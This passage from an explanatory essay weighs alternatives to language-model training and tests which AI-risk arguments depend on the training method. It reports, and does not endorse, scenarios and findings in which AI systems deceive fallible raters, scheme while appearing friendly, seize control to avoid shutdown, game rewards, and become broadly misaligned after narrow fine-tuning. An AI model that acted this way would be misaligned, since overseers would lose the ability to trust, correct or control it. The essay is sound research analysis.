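This is good evidence that frozen weights don't prevent a model from learning something unfamiliar. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because a person can work out one of these games in a sitting, while linear algebra is a large set of ideas that build on each other. Part of the rise may also come from training on similar games, but outsiders can't check whether it does. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

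### Text prediction and models of the world

LeCun wants AI to learn by observation because text leaves out most of what a small child learns from watching objects fall, roll and disappear behind furniture. He also thinks it is a mistake to predict every detail of what comes next. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to do so will waste much of its capacity.

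His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let $x$ be the visible part of a video and $y$ a part the model can't see. One network, $f$, turns each part into a list of numbers that represents its content, and another network, $g$, predicts the representation of the hidden part from that of the visible part. Training reduces the distance

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert$$

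The model can then ignore the leaves, because nothing requires $f$ to represent them. But a network that gave every video the same representation would make the distance zero without learning anything, so researchers need extra measures to prevent that.

Two experiments tested whether predicting tokens can produce a model of the world. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the moves of the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal state, and when they altered that state, its choice of moves changed to match. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. A model gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers was full of impossible streets, and it did much worse when it had to take detours. So next-token training can produce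 a model of the world, but not necessarily one that works in unfamiliar situations.

A 2025 study by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, is the closest thing to a matched test of the two approaches. They showed AI systems pairs of videos in which one broke a basic rule of physics, for example by having an object vanish behind a screen. A JEPA model often identified the impossible video, while multimodal language models and systems that predict pixels were closer to chance. But the researchers measured the JEPA model's prediction errors directly, whereas the language models had to compare the videos and answer in text. The language models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

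The largest well-documented JEPA model is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025. It has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it hadn't seen, such as picking up an object and putting it down. But it needed an attached language model to answer questions about videos. Nobody has shown that a JEPA model without a language model can do mathematics, write software or carry out a long project.

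Danijar Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 (2025) is a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of the world, uses it to predict what its actions will lead to, and practises inside those predictions. Collecting diamonds in Minecraft takes a long sequence of steps, and DreamerV3 was the first system to do it without human examples. It can't talk about what it did, and nobody has demonstrated the method on intellectual work.

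Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, accepts much of LeCun's diagnosis but rejects the remedy. He agrees that language models only match patterns, quickly and automatically. He thinks they lack a layer above them that selects relevant patterns, checks the reasoning, stores earlier commitments and determines when to stop. To illustrate how little it takes to redirect stored patterns, he gave frontier models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition. Every model he tested then answered "8 − 3" with 11. His experiments don't compare language models with world models, so they can't show which is the better base. If he is right, developers would keep the language model and build on top of it.

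### The human cortex

Byrnes's argument from the brain, given earlier as a reason to think that an undiscovered algorithm exists, is also an argument about data efficiency. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek's V4 was trained on over 300,000 times as much text. Children also see, touch and move, and they inherit something from evolution. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain, so it can't contain anything like the knowledge that a language model learns from its training text.

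Some of Byrnes's critics reply that the cortex may do much the same thing as a transformer, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. Language models might then be missing a substitute for the parts of the brain that supply goals and direct learning, and developers could add one to an existing model. Real neurons probably can't run backpropagation in its usual form, so the cortex might use a familiar method that researchers don't recognise. Byrnes answers that if neuroscientists had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, somebody could turn it into a program that did what the cortex does. The dozens of theories about its six-layered structure contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

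Another reply is that Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM work quite differently from transformers internally but only roughly match their performance, which suggests that architecture isn't what limits language models. But all these designs learn from the same kind of text, with the same loss, by gradient descent. If the cortex learns in some other way, their similar results are weak evidence about how good that way of learning could be.

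| Alternative | Largest demonstration | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | AlphaZero, superhuman at chess, shogi and Go | Success where no exact rule determines who won |
| RL inside a learned world model | DreamerV3, diamonds in Minecraft | Language or intellectual work |
| Joint-embedding prediction | V-JEPA 2, about 1 billion parameters, simple robot tasks | Reasoning without an attached language model |
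| Cortex-like learning | Small simulations | Any ability that competes with existing AI |
| Linear attention in a language model | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | A frontier model without any full attention |

Only the last of these, which still learns from human text, has reached the scale of frontier language models, partly because the others have had much less funding. Byrnes also expects the early results of a better method to look poor. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that without imitation, most of the work lies in getting an AI to do anything relevant at all, after which it would pass the human level with little further effort. If he is right, the table would look the same a few years before a breakthrough as it would with no breakthrough coming, so it is weak evidence for or against his view.

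### Three claims about a limit

People who call language models a dead end may mean that language-model training has a limit, that this limit lies below transformative AI, or that some other method will produce transformative AI first. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The current training pipeline has limits. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds at the task, or at least earns partial credit, and a model with frozen weights retains new information only if it writes it down. Developers can reduce these limits with staged rewards, better memory or weight updates, so they may not apply to later versions of the pipeline.

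None of the experiments shows that language-model training will reach its limit before it produces transformative AI. Whether it will depends partly on whether transforming the economy would take new concepts on the scale of linear algebra. Perhaps it wouldn't, because millions of copies of a system that could only recombine existing ideas, but did so competently in every field, might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Byrnes believes that language models will never found and run a large company on their own, even with RLVR and better supporting software. But he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he won't argue for that belief there, that he could be wrong, and that we will probably find out quite soon.

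Another method could also produce transformative AI first, even if the pipeline would eventually have done so. In the earlier two-route model, whose inputs are invented, another method comes first in 52% of cases. That total consists of 40% in which the pipeline can't produce transformative AI at all and only 12% in which it could have, but later. On those numbers, evidence about where the pipeline's limit lies matters far more than evidence about how fast the alternatives are improving.

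Language models might also discover the method that replaces them. Byrnes expects them to be no more than useful research tools, like earlier software, and says that even if they did find it, he would still worry mainly about the new kind of AI. Such a discovery would count as replacing language-model training, however much language models had contributed, because the question here is how developers will train the first transformative AI.

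In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would give a model the same job for six months and compare it with a copy whose memory they erase every evening. The 60% chance that the pipeline can suffice should go up if the first model kept getting better at the parts of the job that nobody had written down, and down if the two were still about equally good in the sixth month.

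## Which risk arguments depend on the training method

We don't yet know whether today's training pipeline will produce the first transformative AI, and the answer matters more for some arguments about safety than for others. Some reasons to expect danger apply to any system that pursues goals well, whether or not it is a neural network, while some reasons for optimism apply only to a model that learned its behaviour from human writing and has had little reinforcement learning since.

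### Arguments that name no method

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share many intermediate aims, and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea as "instrumental convergence". An AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells snacks would both do better with more computers, and neither can do its job if it is switched off. An AI with almost any ambitious goal therefore has some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

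Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a situation $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The remaining terms remove the reward for $s$ itself and convert the total to a per-step average.

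Suppose a very patient agent has to settle permanently in one of ten states. One is "off", and the agent can reach the other nine only by staying on. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, then on average being off is worth 0.5 and the best of the other nine states is worth 0.9. Staying on gives the agent more power, and it is the best choice nine times out of ten because the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the ten states. The general theorem doesn't assume random rewards. It says that in environments with a suitable symmetry, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its values to the states favour keeping more options open.

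But counting possible goals doesn't predict which goals training will produce. If developers could reliably train an AI to rank "off" highest whenever they asked for it, the AI would have none of the goals that favour staying on, even though those would still be nine out of ten possible goals. The theorem is also about optimal agents, and trained networks aren't optimal, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to many other ways of making decisions. And avoiding shutdown in a world of ten states requires far less capability than taking over the real world.

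MIRI's argument from utility functions, described in the opening section, has a similar gap. In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that every possible sequence of actions maximises some utility function, so we can't predict an agent's behaviour from the fact that it has one. We also need to know what its preferences are about. For example, an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power might lock him away somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it to him later. An AI that wants him to have power continuously would presumably let him correct it. Both AIs are coherent, but only the first has a reason to lock him up, because it cares solely about the eventual outcome.

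A commenter objected that an AI's preferences about its own conduct may not carry over to a successor it builds. Someone who hates picking up insects may happily build a robot to do it, and an AI that merely dislikes committing murder might build a successor without that dislike. Byrnes answered that a wish for the world to keep some property at all times would carry over. Neither could settle which kind of preference an AI will have, because that depends on how developers train it. Instrumental convergence applies to every training method, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of disaster under any of them without a further premise about goals.

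### Arguments that need only a learned system

Experiments with game-playing AI show two ways training can produce a goal that nobody intended. One is specification gaming, in which the system does what the reward function literally rewards. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race, but the reward was the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

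A different learning algorithm wouldn't have removed the problem. Suppose circling earns 10 points a second and finishing the race earns 1,000 points once (invented figures). Circling then scores higher in any game longer than 100 seconds, and a more capable learner will find that strategy more reliably. Byrnes also mentions PlayFun, a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. PlayFun chose its moves by searching through possible button presses and had no neural network, so specification gaming can occur even at degree 4.

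In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that also earned reward in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward gave no basis for learning one rather than the other.

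This failure depends on the training method somewhat more than specification gaming does. Byrnes points out that an agent that keeps learning trains on each mistake as soon as it makes it. A CoinRun agent that kept training after release would miss a few coins, get no reward and adjust. Continual learning doesn't help with actions that people can't undo, such as the agent copying itself to an outside computer or editing its own reward function, because the correction comes too late. It also doesn't help when an agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change its goals, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

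Neither example comes close to a catastrophe. The system steering the boat had no goals outside the game's lagoon and no knowledge of OpenAI, which trained it. Anyone who argues from such failures to a takeover has to explain why a system would acquire an ambitious unintended goal, understand its own situation, and hide the goal from its developers.

### Takeover by way of human feedback

Cotra tries to supply that explanation for one particular method, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Developers train a single large network on many kinds of work, from writing software to forecasting, with RL based on human judgements and other measures of performance. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions:

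- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can and don't stop before a model could defeat humanity.
- The method scales far enough to produce models that can advance science and technology on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the assumption about scaling plausible. She adopts the other two to show what happens without special precautions, not because she thinks they are true. "More likely than not" is therefore not her estimate of the overall risk.

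She tells the argument as a story about a company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex in one giant run and then releases it into a world much like today's. Training makes Alex a creative planner that knows it is a machine-learning model and understands how people evaluate it. Human raters make mistakes, so Alex can earn the most reward by always looking safe and deceiving the raters when that earns a higher rating. After release, many copies of Alex transform science so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Taking control then becomes a better strategy than continuing to please people. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to be more patient.

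The argument that raters' mistakes encourage deception is sound but limited. Suppose raters misjudge 2% of questions, rejecting the true answer and approving a false one. A model that is always honest gets approval 98% of the time, while one that tells raters what they already believe gets it every time. Training therefore favours telling raters what they believe, if the model can predict where they are wrong. RLVR has the same flaw wherever a test contains a bug. But the advantage in this example is only two percentage points, and whether the model learns to exploit it depends on how hard developers optimise and how close they keep the model to its starting point.

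The step from deception to takeover is weaker. In the lab, a model that seeks reward for its own sake can look just like one that has learned to please raters or one with a general habit of being helpful. Cotra answers that seizing control would serve Alex whether it wanted reward or something else. This is the instrumental convergence argument again, and it still needs the premise that the model has ambitious aims. A model with a habit of obedience and no such aims would gain nothing from a takeover. Cotra expects ambitious aims because companies will deliberately train models for long-term planning, which supports the premise but doesn't prove it.

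Her argument depends only partly on the pipeline. Alex begins by predicting data and imitating people, but nothing later in the story depends on this. If Magma started from random weights instead, and fallible people still gave the rewards, the reasoning about deception would be the same. A change to degree 3 would mainly undermine the claim in her title that this pipeline is the easiest path to transformative AI.

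Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's at the time, makes a similar case for a general audience in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022). He argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, assuming that developers take no specific countermeasures and keep pushing their systems to be more autonomous, creative and ambitious. He uses "aim" to mean only that a system makes choices and plans selected to reach a certain state, as the chess computer Deep Blue did with checkmate. An assistant asked to buy a great television at a great price has many more possible moves than a chess computer, including lying to a seller or exploiting a security hole. Karnofsky expects companies to notice such behaviour and train it away, but he worries that they will remove only what they detect and so reward whatever they miss.

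Suppose, in his example, that he wrongly believes relations between men and women were bad before agriculture, and he marks down an AI that correctly tells him otherwise. The rules "answer honestly" and "give the answer the judge will think is correct" earn the same ratings where he is right, but the second earns higher ratings where he is wrong. He finds this part of his case more convincing than the later step, which argues that unintended aims would endanger all of humanity.

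Karnofsky describes today's training as trial and error in which the AI's first attempts are fairly random. That description fits AlphaZero better than a language model, whose first attempt in RL is already a passable imitation of a person. His argument therefore applies to degree 3 almost unchanged. It is weakest for today's training, because it leaves out pretraining.

### Reassurance from human text

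Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope base much of their optimism on pretraining. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that moral judgements appear throughout human writing, and that human values must be simple enough for children to learn within a few years. They conclude that a language model will learn these values well before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

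A learner can know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does. The inference from knowing to caring is stronger for a language model than for most learners, because a pretrained model's predictions are also its behaviour. If it has learned what a considerate person would write next, it will write that. But it has also learned what villains write, so developers still need post-training to make the considerate behaviour dominant. The argument requires a base model trained on human data and later training that preserves what the base model learned. It fails at degree 3, and weakens at degrees 1 and 2 as the amount of RL increases.

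They also argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network towards the behaviour the developers reward, whereas parents can't adjust a child's brain directly. The same is true of AlphaZero, so the argument holds until degree 4. However, gradient descent also adjusted every weight of the CoinRun agent, which still learned to run past the coin. Direct access to the weights helps developers only if the training data distinguish the goal they want from other goals.

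In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend language agents. These are programs that store goals, plans and memories as ordinary text and repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step. If someone tells a language agent to organise a party, it writes a plan and follows it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent avoids specification gaming, because a person states the goal in plain language and the model understands it much as people do. They argue that it also avoids goal misgeneralisation, because nobody has to train the goal into the network, and that people can read its plans.

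In 2023 this was a fair description of agents that developers built by adding software to a finished language model. Since 2025 developers have trained models by RL inside the environments where they will act, so part of what an agent pursues now comes from a reward function rather than its instructions. The written plan may also be an incomplete guide to what the model will do. The argument can therefore fail at degree 1, where training has the same stages in different proportions.

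### Byrnes's argument about imitation and reward

Byrnes accepts much of the optimists' account of earlier language models but denies that it will apply to the AI he expects. He made this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* and again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Random actions would essentially never found a company or prove a hard theorem, so if an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who could do it, or it chooses actions for their results, which he calls consequentialism.

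Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to predict "a", and predicting "a" in that context is the same operation as writing it. A person listening to a speaker may also predict the next sound, but to say it she must send commands to her own mouth, and no simple rule converts the prediction into those commands. Byrnes says people imitate each other because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, or avoid it because someone he despises does.

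An agent that learns only from reward treats people's behaviour as information. Byrnes imagines watching a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which gives her a reason to queue only if she already wants ice cream. Understanding what Ahmed wants doesn't change this, since hunters also think about what their prey wants. Most people do feel some desire to fit in with others and care about them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that an AI won't have unless somebody builds them in.

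Friendly behaviour is therefore stronger evidence against a planned betrayal in a model that reproduces human writing than in an agent without imitation or social drives. In human writing, people are seldom kind as the first step in a plan to betray someone, so a model that reproduces that writing seldom will be either. In the other kind of agent, kindness is evidence only that being kind helps the agent achieve its goals. If it helps in 95% of situations, the agent has no reason to be kind in the other 5%. Byrnes expects such agents to scheme, which means behaving well so that they can pursue other goals later.

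Byrnes gives a rough sketch of how post-training could gradually move a language model towards this. Suppose a base model's behaviour is 45% reliably nice, 5% nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 50% unhelpful or incoherent (the percentages are invented, since he gives only a diagram). RLHF removes the unhelpful half but leaves the ratio of reliable to conditional niceness at nine to one, because raters can't tell the two apart. RLVR rewards success by any means that pass the check, and Byrnes thinks this increases the share of behaviour that is only conditionally nice. Better tests would slow the change, but he doesn't know whether they could stop it.

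He is therefore pessimistic whichever way training develops. If language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, he thinks they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and some other method will produce superintelligence. If developers find a way to take language models that far, he thinks they will have to make reward the main source of behaviour. He supports this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and told to develop new sciences. They would need a measure of success to decide which ideas to keep, or their errors would compound. As they learned more from that measure, human text would account for less of their behaviour.

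Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward function of brain-like AGI as computer code. If they try to teach a powerful learner that "it's bad to lie", he thinks it will learn that "it's bad to be caught lying", because both earn the same reward in every case the programmers can check. Using a trained model as the reward function doesn't reassure him. He argues that RLHF works because it only slightly adjusts a model that pretraining has already made capable, while an agent trained from scratch needs much stronger optimisation, which would find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewards.

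He does think a solution probably exists. Human brains learn from rewards too, and many people are sincerely kind, so some reward function produces kindness under some conditions. He guesses that the relevant part of that function would fit in dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to find that code in his own research. He predicts that AI will be ruthless if nobody finds it.

### What the bits measure

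Byrnes claims that language models get about 99% of their competent behaviour from imitation. To support this, he makes up some figures for how often a model would produce a difficult proof after each stage of training. We can convert each improvement into bits with

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

so that every doubling of the success rate counts as one bit.

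| Stage | Success rate afterwards | Bits gained | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | $10^{-50}$ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 156 of 164 bits, or 95%. That is a little below the 99% he claims but supports the same point. The small share from post-training is consistent with the previous section's experiments by Yue and colleagues, which Byrnes cites with some caution.

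But the percentage depends heavily on the untrained model's chance of success, which falls as the answer gets longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model has a chance of about $10^{-50}$ of writing a particular ten-token answer and about $10^{-500}$ of writing a particular 100-token answer. Using the longer answer raises pretraining's share to 99.5%, even if every later success rate stays the same. Many of the bits credited to pretraining therefore reflect how hard it is to write anything readable.

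Bits also don't measure usefulness. A model whose chance of producing the proof rose from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{-20}$ would gain about 100 bits and still never produce it in practice. Raising a success rate from 1% to 30% takes fewer than five bits and could make a model useful enough to sell. RL also isn't limited to a few bits. The small model that Sun and colleagues trained on robot-sorting puzzles went from a success rate below about one in 4,000 to nearly 100%, a gain of about 12 bits or more on a single family of tasks. If developers repeat this with harder and harder tasks, the gains can add up.

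Most importantly for safety, a count of bits towards a correct proof doesn't measure motives. If a pretrained model behaves deceptively in 1% of cases, raising that to 99% takes $\log_2 99$, or about 6.6 bits. Post-training supplies 8.2 bits in Byrnes's example, which is enough to make a rare disposition dominant if the reward happens to favour it. Byrnes's calculation supports his claim that pretraining makes competent behaviour available, but experiments are needed to find out whether human-like motives survive RL.

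Byrnes recognises that imitation may not stay dominant. He says that his rule of thumb could fail if RLVR scales up far enough, and that people should then worry more about scheming in language models. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he adds that RL could use most of the compute without eliminating pretraining's influence, because RL provides much less information per unit of compute than pretraining does. So Cursor's disclosure that post-training used more compute than pretraining wouldn't by itself show that reward has replaced imitation as the main source of behaviour.

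### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, doubts that a new method would be so completely different from today's. Byrnes uses MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned the rules of its games for itself, as his model when he thinks about the safety of brain-like AGI. Greenblatt replied that if a method like MuZero became dominant, developers would probably use language models as a component of it. He also expects many safety techniques to transfer, including RLHF, interpretability (working out what a network is doing internally) and control (preventing harm even from an AI that is scheming).

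Greenblatt's point about components seems right for most kinds of work. Byrnes says that today's RL fails in many settings outside games, and a pretrained model would give a new RL method a large head start. A system that combined the two might still belong at degree 2, with a base that comes from human data. But a human-like starting point doesn't guarantee a human-like result after a great deal of RL. Greenblatt's reply therefore counts against Byrnes's claim that future AI will involve no imitation, but much less against his claim that reward can dilute what imitation provides.

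A second reply is that an unknown method might be easier to control than a language model. When a reader suggested this, Byrnes answered that he was comparing language models with methods in which RL plays a more central role, not with a completely unknown algorithm, and that he thinks more RL generally makes AI less safe. That is a fair answer, but it narrows his conclusion. On his argument, a paradigm shift increases risk only if the new method is driven by reward or plans towards an objective. He believes that LeCun's proposal and Silver and Sutton's both fit this description, and has criticised both for lacking a solution to alignment. His argument wouldn't apply to a method that let people inspect and edit what a system was trying to do, though nobody has shown that such a method could produce transformative AI.

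One commenter compared AI training with human evolution. People who seemed to be good allies did better, and the easiest way to seem like a good friend over many years may be to become one, since constant pretence is tiring and others often see through it. Developers could put similar pressure on an AI, and they can also see all of its behaviour and test it in invented situations. Byrnes thinks pretence tires people emotionally, not intellectually, and would be easy for an AI without social feelings. He also argues that evolution selected the brain's reward function itself, while AI developers normally choose the reward function and train only the behaviour. His second point is stronger because it explains why the same outward pressure could produce sincerity in people and pretence in an AI.

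The most direct challenge came from a commenter who gave better than even odds that character training would keep language models nice as they became capable inventors and entrepreneurs. Character training teaches a model to behave according to a written description of good character, and developers could repeat it between rounds of RL. Byrnes replied that character training relies on associations from human text. In a world where everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would make it lie. If the weights drift far enough from pretraining, he argues, training on the description may no longer produce the right behaviour. But his example shows only that the associations have to survive, and repeated character training might preserve them. The disagreement is about how quickly RL weakens these associations, and neither side gave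 figures.

### How far each argument reaches

These arguments depend less on the degree of change than on how much behaviour comes from reward and how much from imitation. Cotra and Byrnes both expect trouble from optimisation against a reward that people can't specify properly. Belrose and Pope expect human text to keep shaping a model's motives throughout training. A developer could move from the situation Belrose and Pope describe to the one Cotra describes by doing much more RL and dropping the KL penalty, and the change would still be degree 1.

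Reassuring arguments tend to fail after smaller changes to the training method than alarming arguments do, because they rely on specific facts about the present method. This isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The alarming arguments that hold under every change do so because they assume very little about training, and for the same reason they can't show that any particular system will have dangerous goals. An argument marked "fails" in the table no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

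| Argument | Points towards | What it needs | Degree at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems | Danger | A separate premise that the AI has ambitious goals about future outcomes | None, but incomplete at every degree |
| Specification gaming | Danger | Strong optimisation of an imperfect measure | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Danger | Goals that the system learns, and situations unlike its training | 4, if people write the goal in directly; at 2, continual learning can correct reversible mistakes |
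| Cotra on human feedback | Danger | RL that scales far, with rewards from fallible judges | 3 for the claim about the easiest path; the reasoning about deception survives |
| Karnofsky on trial and error | Danger | Black-box training on results, and developers who push for ambition | 4, if the new method isn't black-box trial and error |
| Belrose and Pope on human values | Safety | A base from human text, and later training that preserves its motives | 3, or 1 to 2 with enough RL |
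| Belrose and Pope on direct control of the weights | Safety | Gradient descent, and data that distinguish good goals from bad | 4 |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents | Safety | Goals that come from written instructions, and plans that people can trust | 1, if RL shapes the agent's goals |
| Byrnes on why today's models are mostly nice | Safety | Behaviour that comes mainly from imitation | 3, or 1 to 2 with enough RL |
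| Byrnes on reward-driven agents | Danger | Behaviour that comes mainly from reward, and no reward function that produces kindness | None in particular; it fails wherever imitation stays dominant or the new method isn't driven by reward |

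## What experiments and incidents show about human text, reinforcement learning and model behaviour

Some experiments provide figures on two claims in the dispute between Byrnes and his critics: that pretraining on human text makes models better behaved, and that more RL erodes this good behaviour. Researchers have tested part of the first claim directly by changing the text used in pretraining. The evidence on the second comes from a few RL experiments, comparisons between commercial models, and incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems.

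### Characters learned in pretraining

A network that predicts novels, speeches and forum arguments has to predict what many kinds of people would say next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it therefore learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training a model on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write that response.

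Two findings suggest that AI assistants still draw on the human text they learned from before post-training. When Claude Opus 4's private reasoning began with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was making paperclips. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that, but paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Researchers also found a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to acting as an assistant. The same direction already existed in the base model, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

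But the preferences that post-training gives the Assistant can also affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal chances.

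Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their post mostly explains known results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction tested in advance. They are also unsure how complete their account is. Even if it is right, it doesn't imply that human text makes models good, since the characters in that text include villains.

### Changing what the pretraining data say about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the AI-related text they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations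 for one model and well for the other.

The models then answered thousands of questions with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training, chose the bad option.

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
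|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These results support a different claim from the optimists'. Human writing about AI made the model behave worse, and the text that helped most came from other language models. The experiment shows that 1% of the data can greatly affect behaviour, but it can't show the overall effect of human writing in general, because all four models learned from it.

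The harmful effect is less certain than the helpful one. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may both reflect a model with little preference, but 9% is too low to be explained that way.

The helpful effect mostly survived post-training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same instruction tuning and DPO, based on Olmo 3's. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. We can measure how much of the advantage from pretraining remains after an amount $r$ of later training as

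$$\rho(r) = \frac{m_{\text{ordinary}}(r) - m_{\text{good}}(r)}{m_{\text{ordinary}}(0) - m_{\text{good}}(0)}$$

where $m$ is the rate of bad choices. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after it, so $\rho$ is about 0.7. That is only a rough figure, because the instructions to the models differed between the two measurements.

Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They also found that developers can get most of the benefit of good examples without restarting training. A model given these examples in only the last 1% of base training made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given them throughout. The models with good examples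 scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

The study's main limit on the question of RL is that its post-training included no RLVR, so the value of 0.7 gives no evidence about what happens when a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a task with tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition.

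### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, training on the same kind of code didn't cause this broad misalignment.

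The persona account offers an explanation, which a small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that a model gives 99% weight to a careful assistant who inserts a security hole once in a thousand requests, and 1% to a malicious one who does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, a single insecure answer raises the malicious character's weight to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 83\%$$

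If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the weight on each would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think that fine-tuning only loosely resembles this kind of updating. But OpenAI researchers found a mechanism in GPT-4o consistent with this account, an internal feature that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it.

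The effect is broad but uneven, and the unevenness depends partly on the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used only a model's internal state on each test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well without causing broad misalignment.

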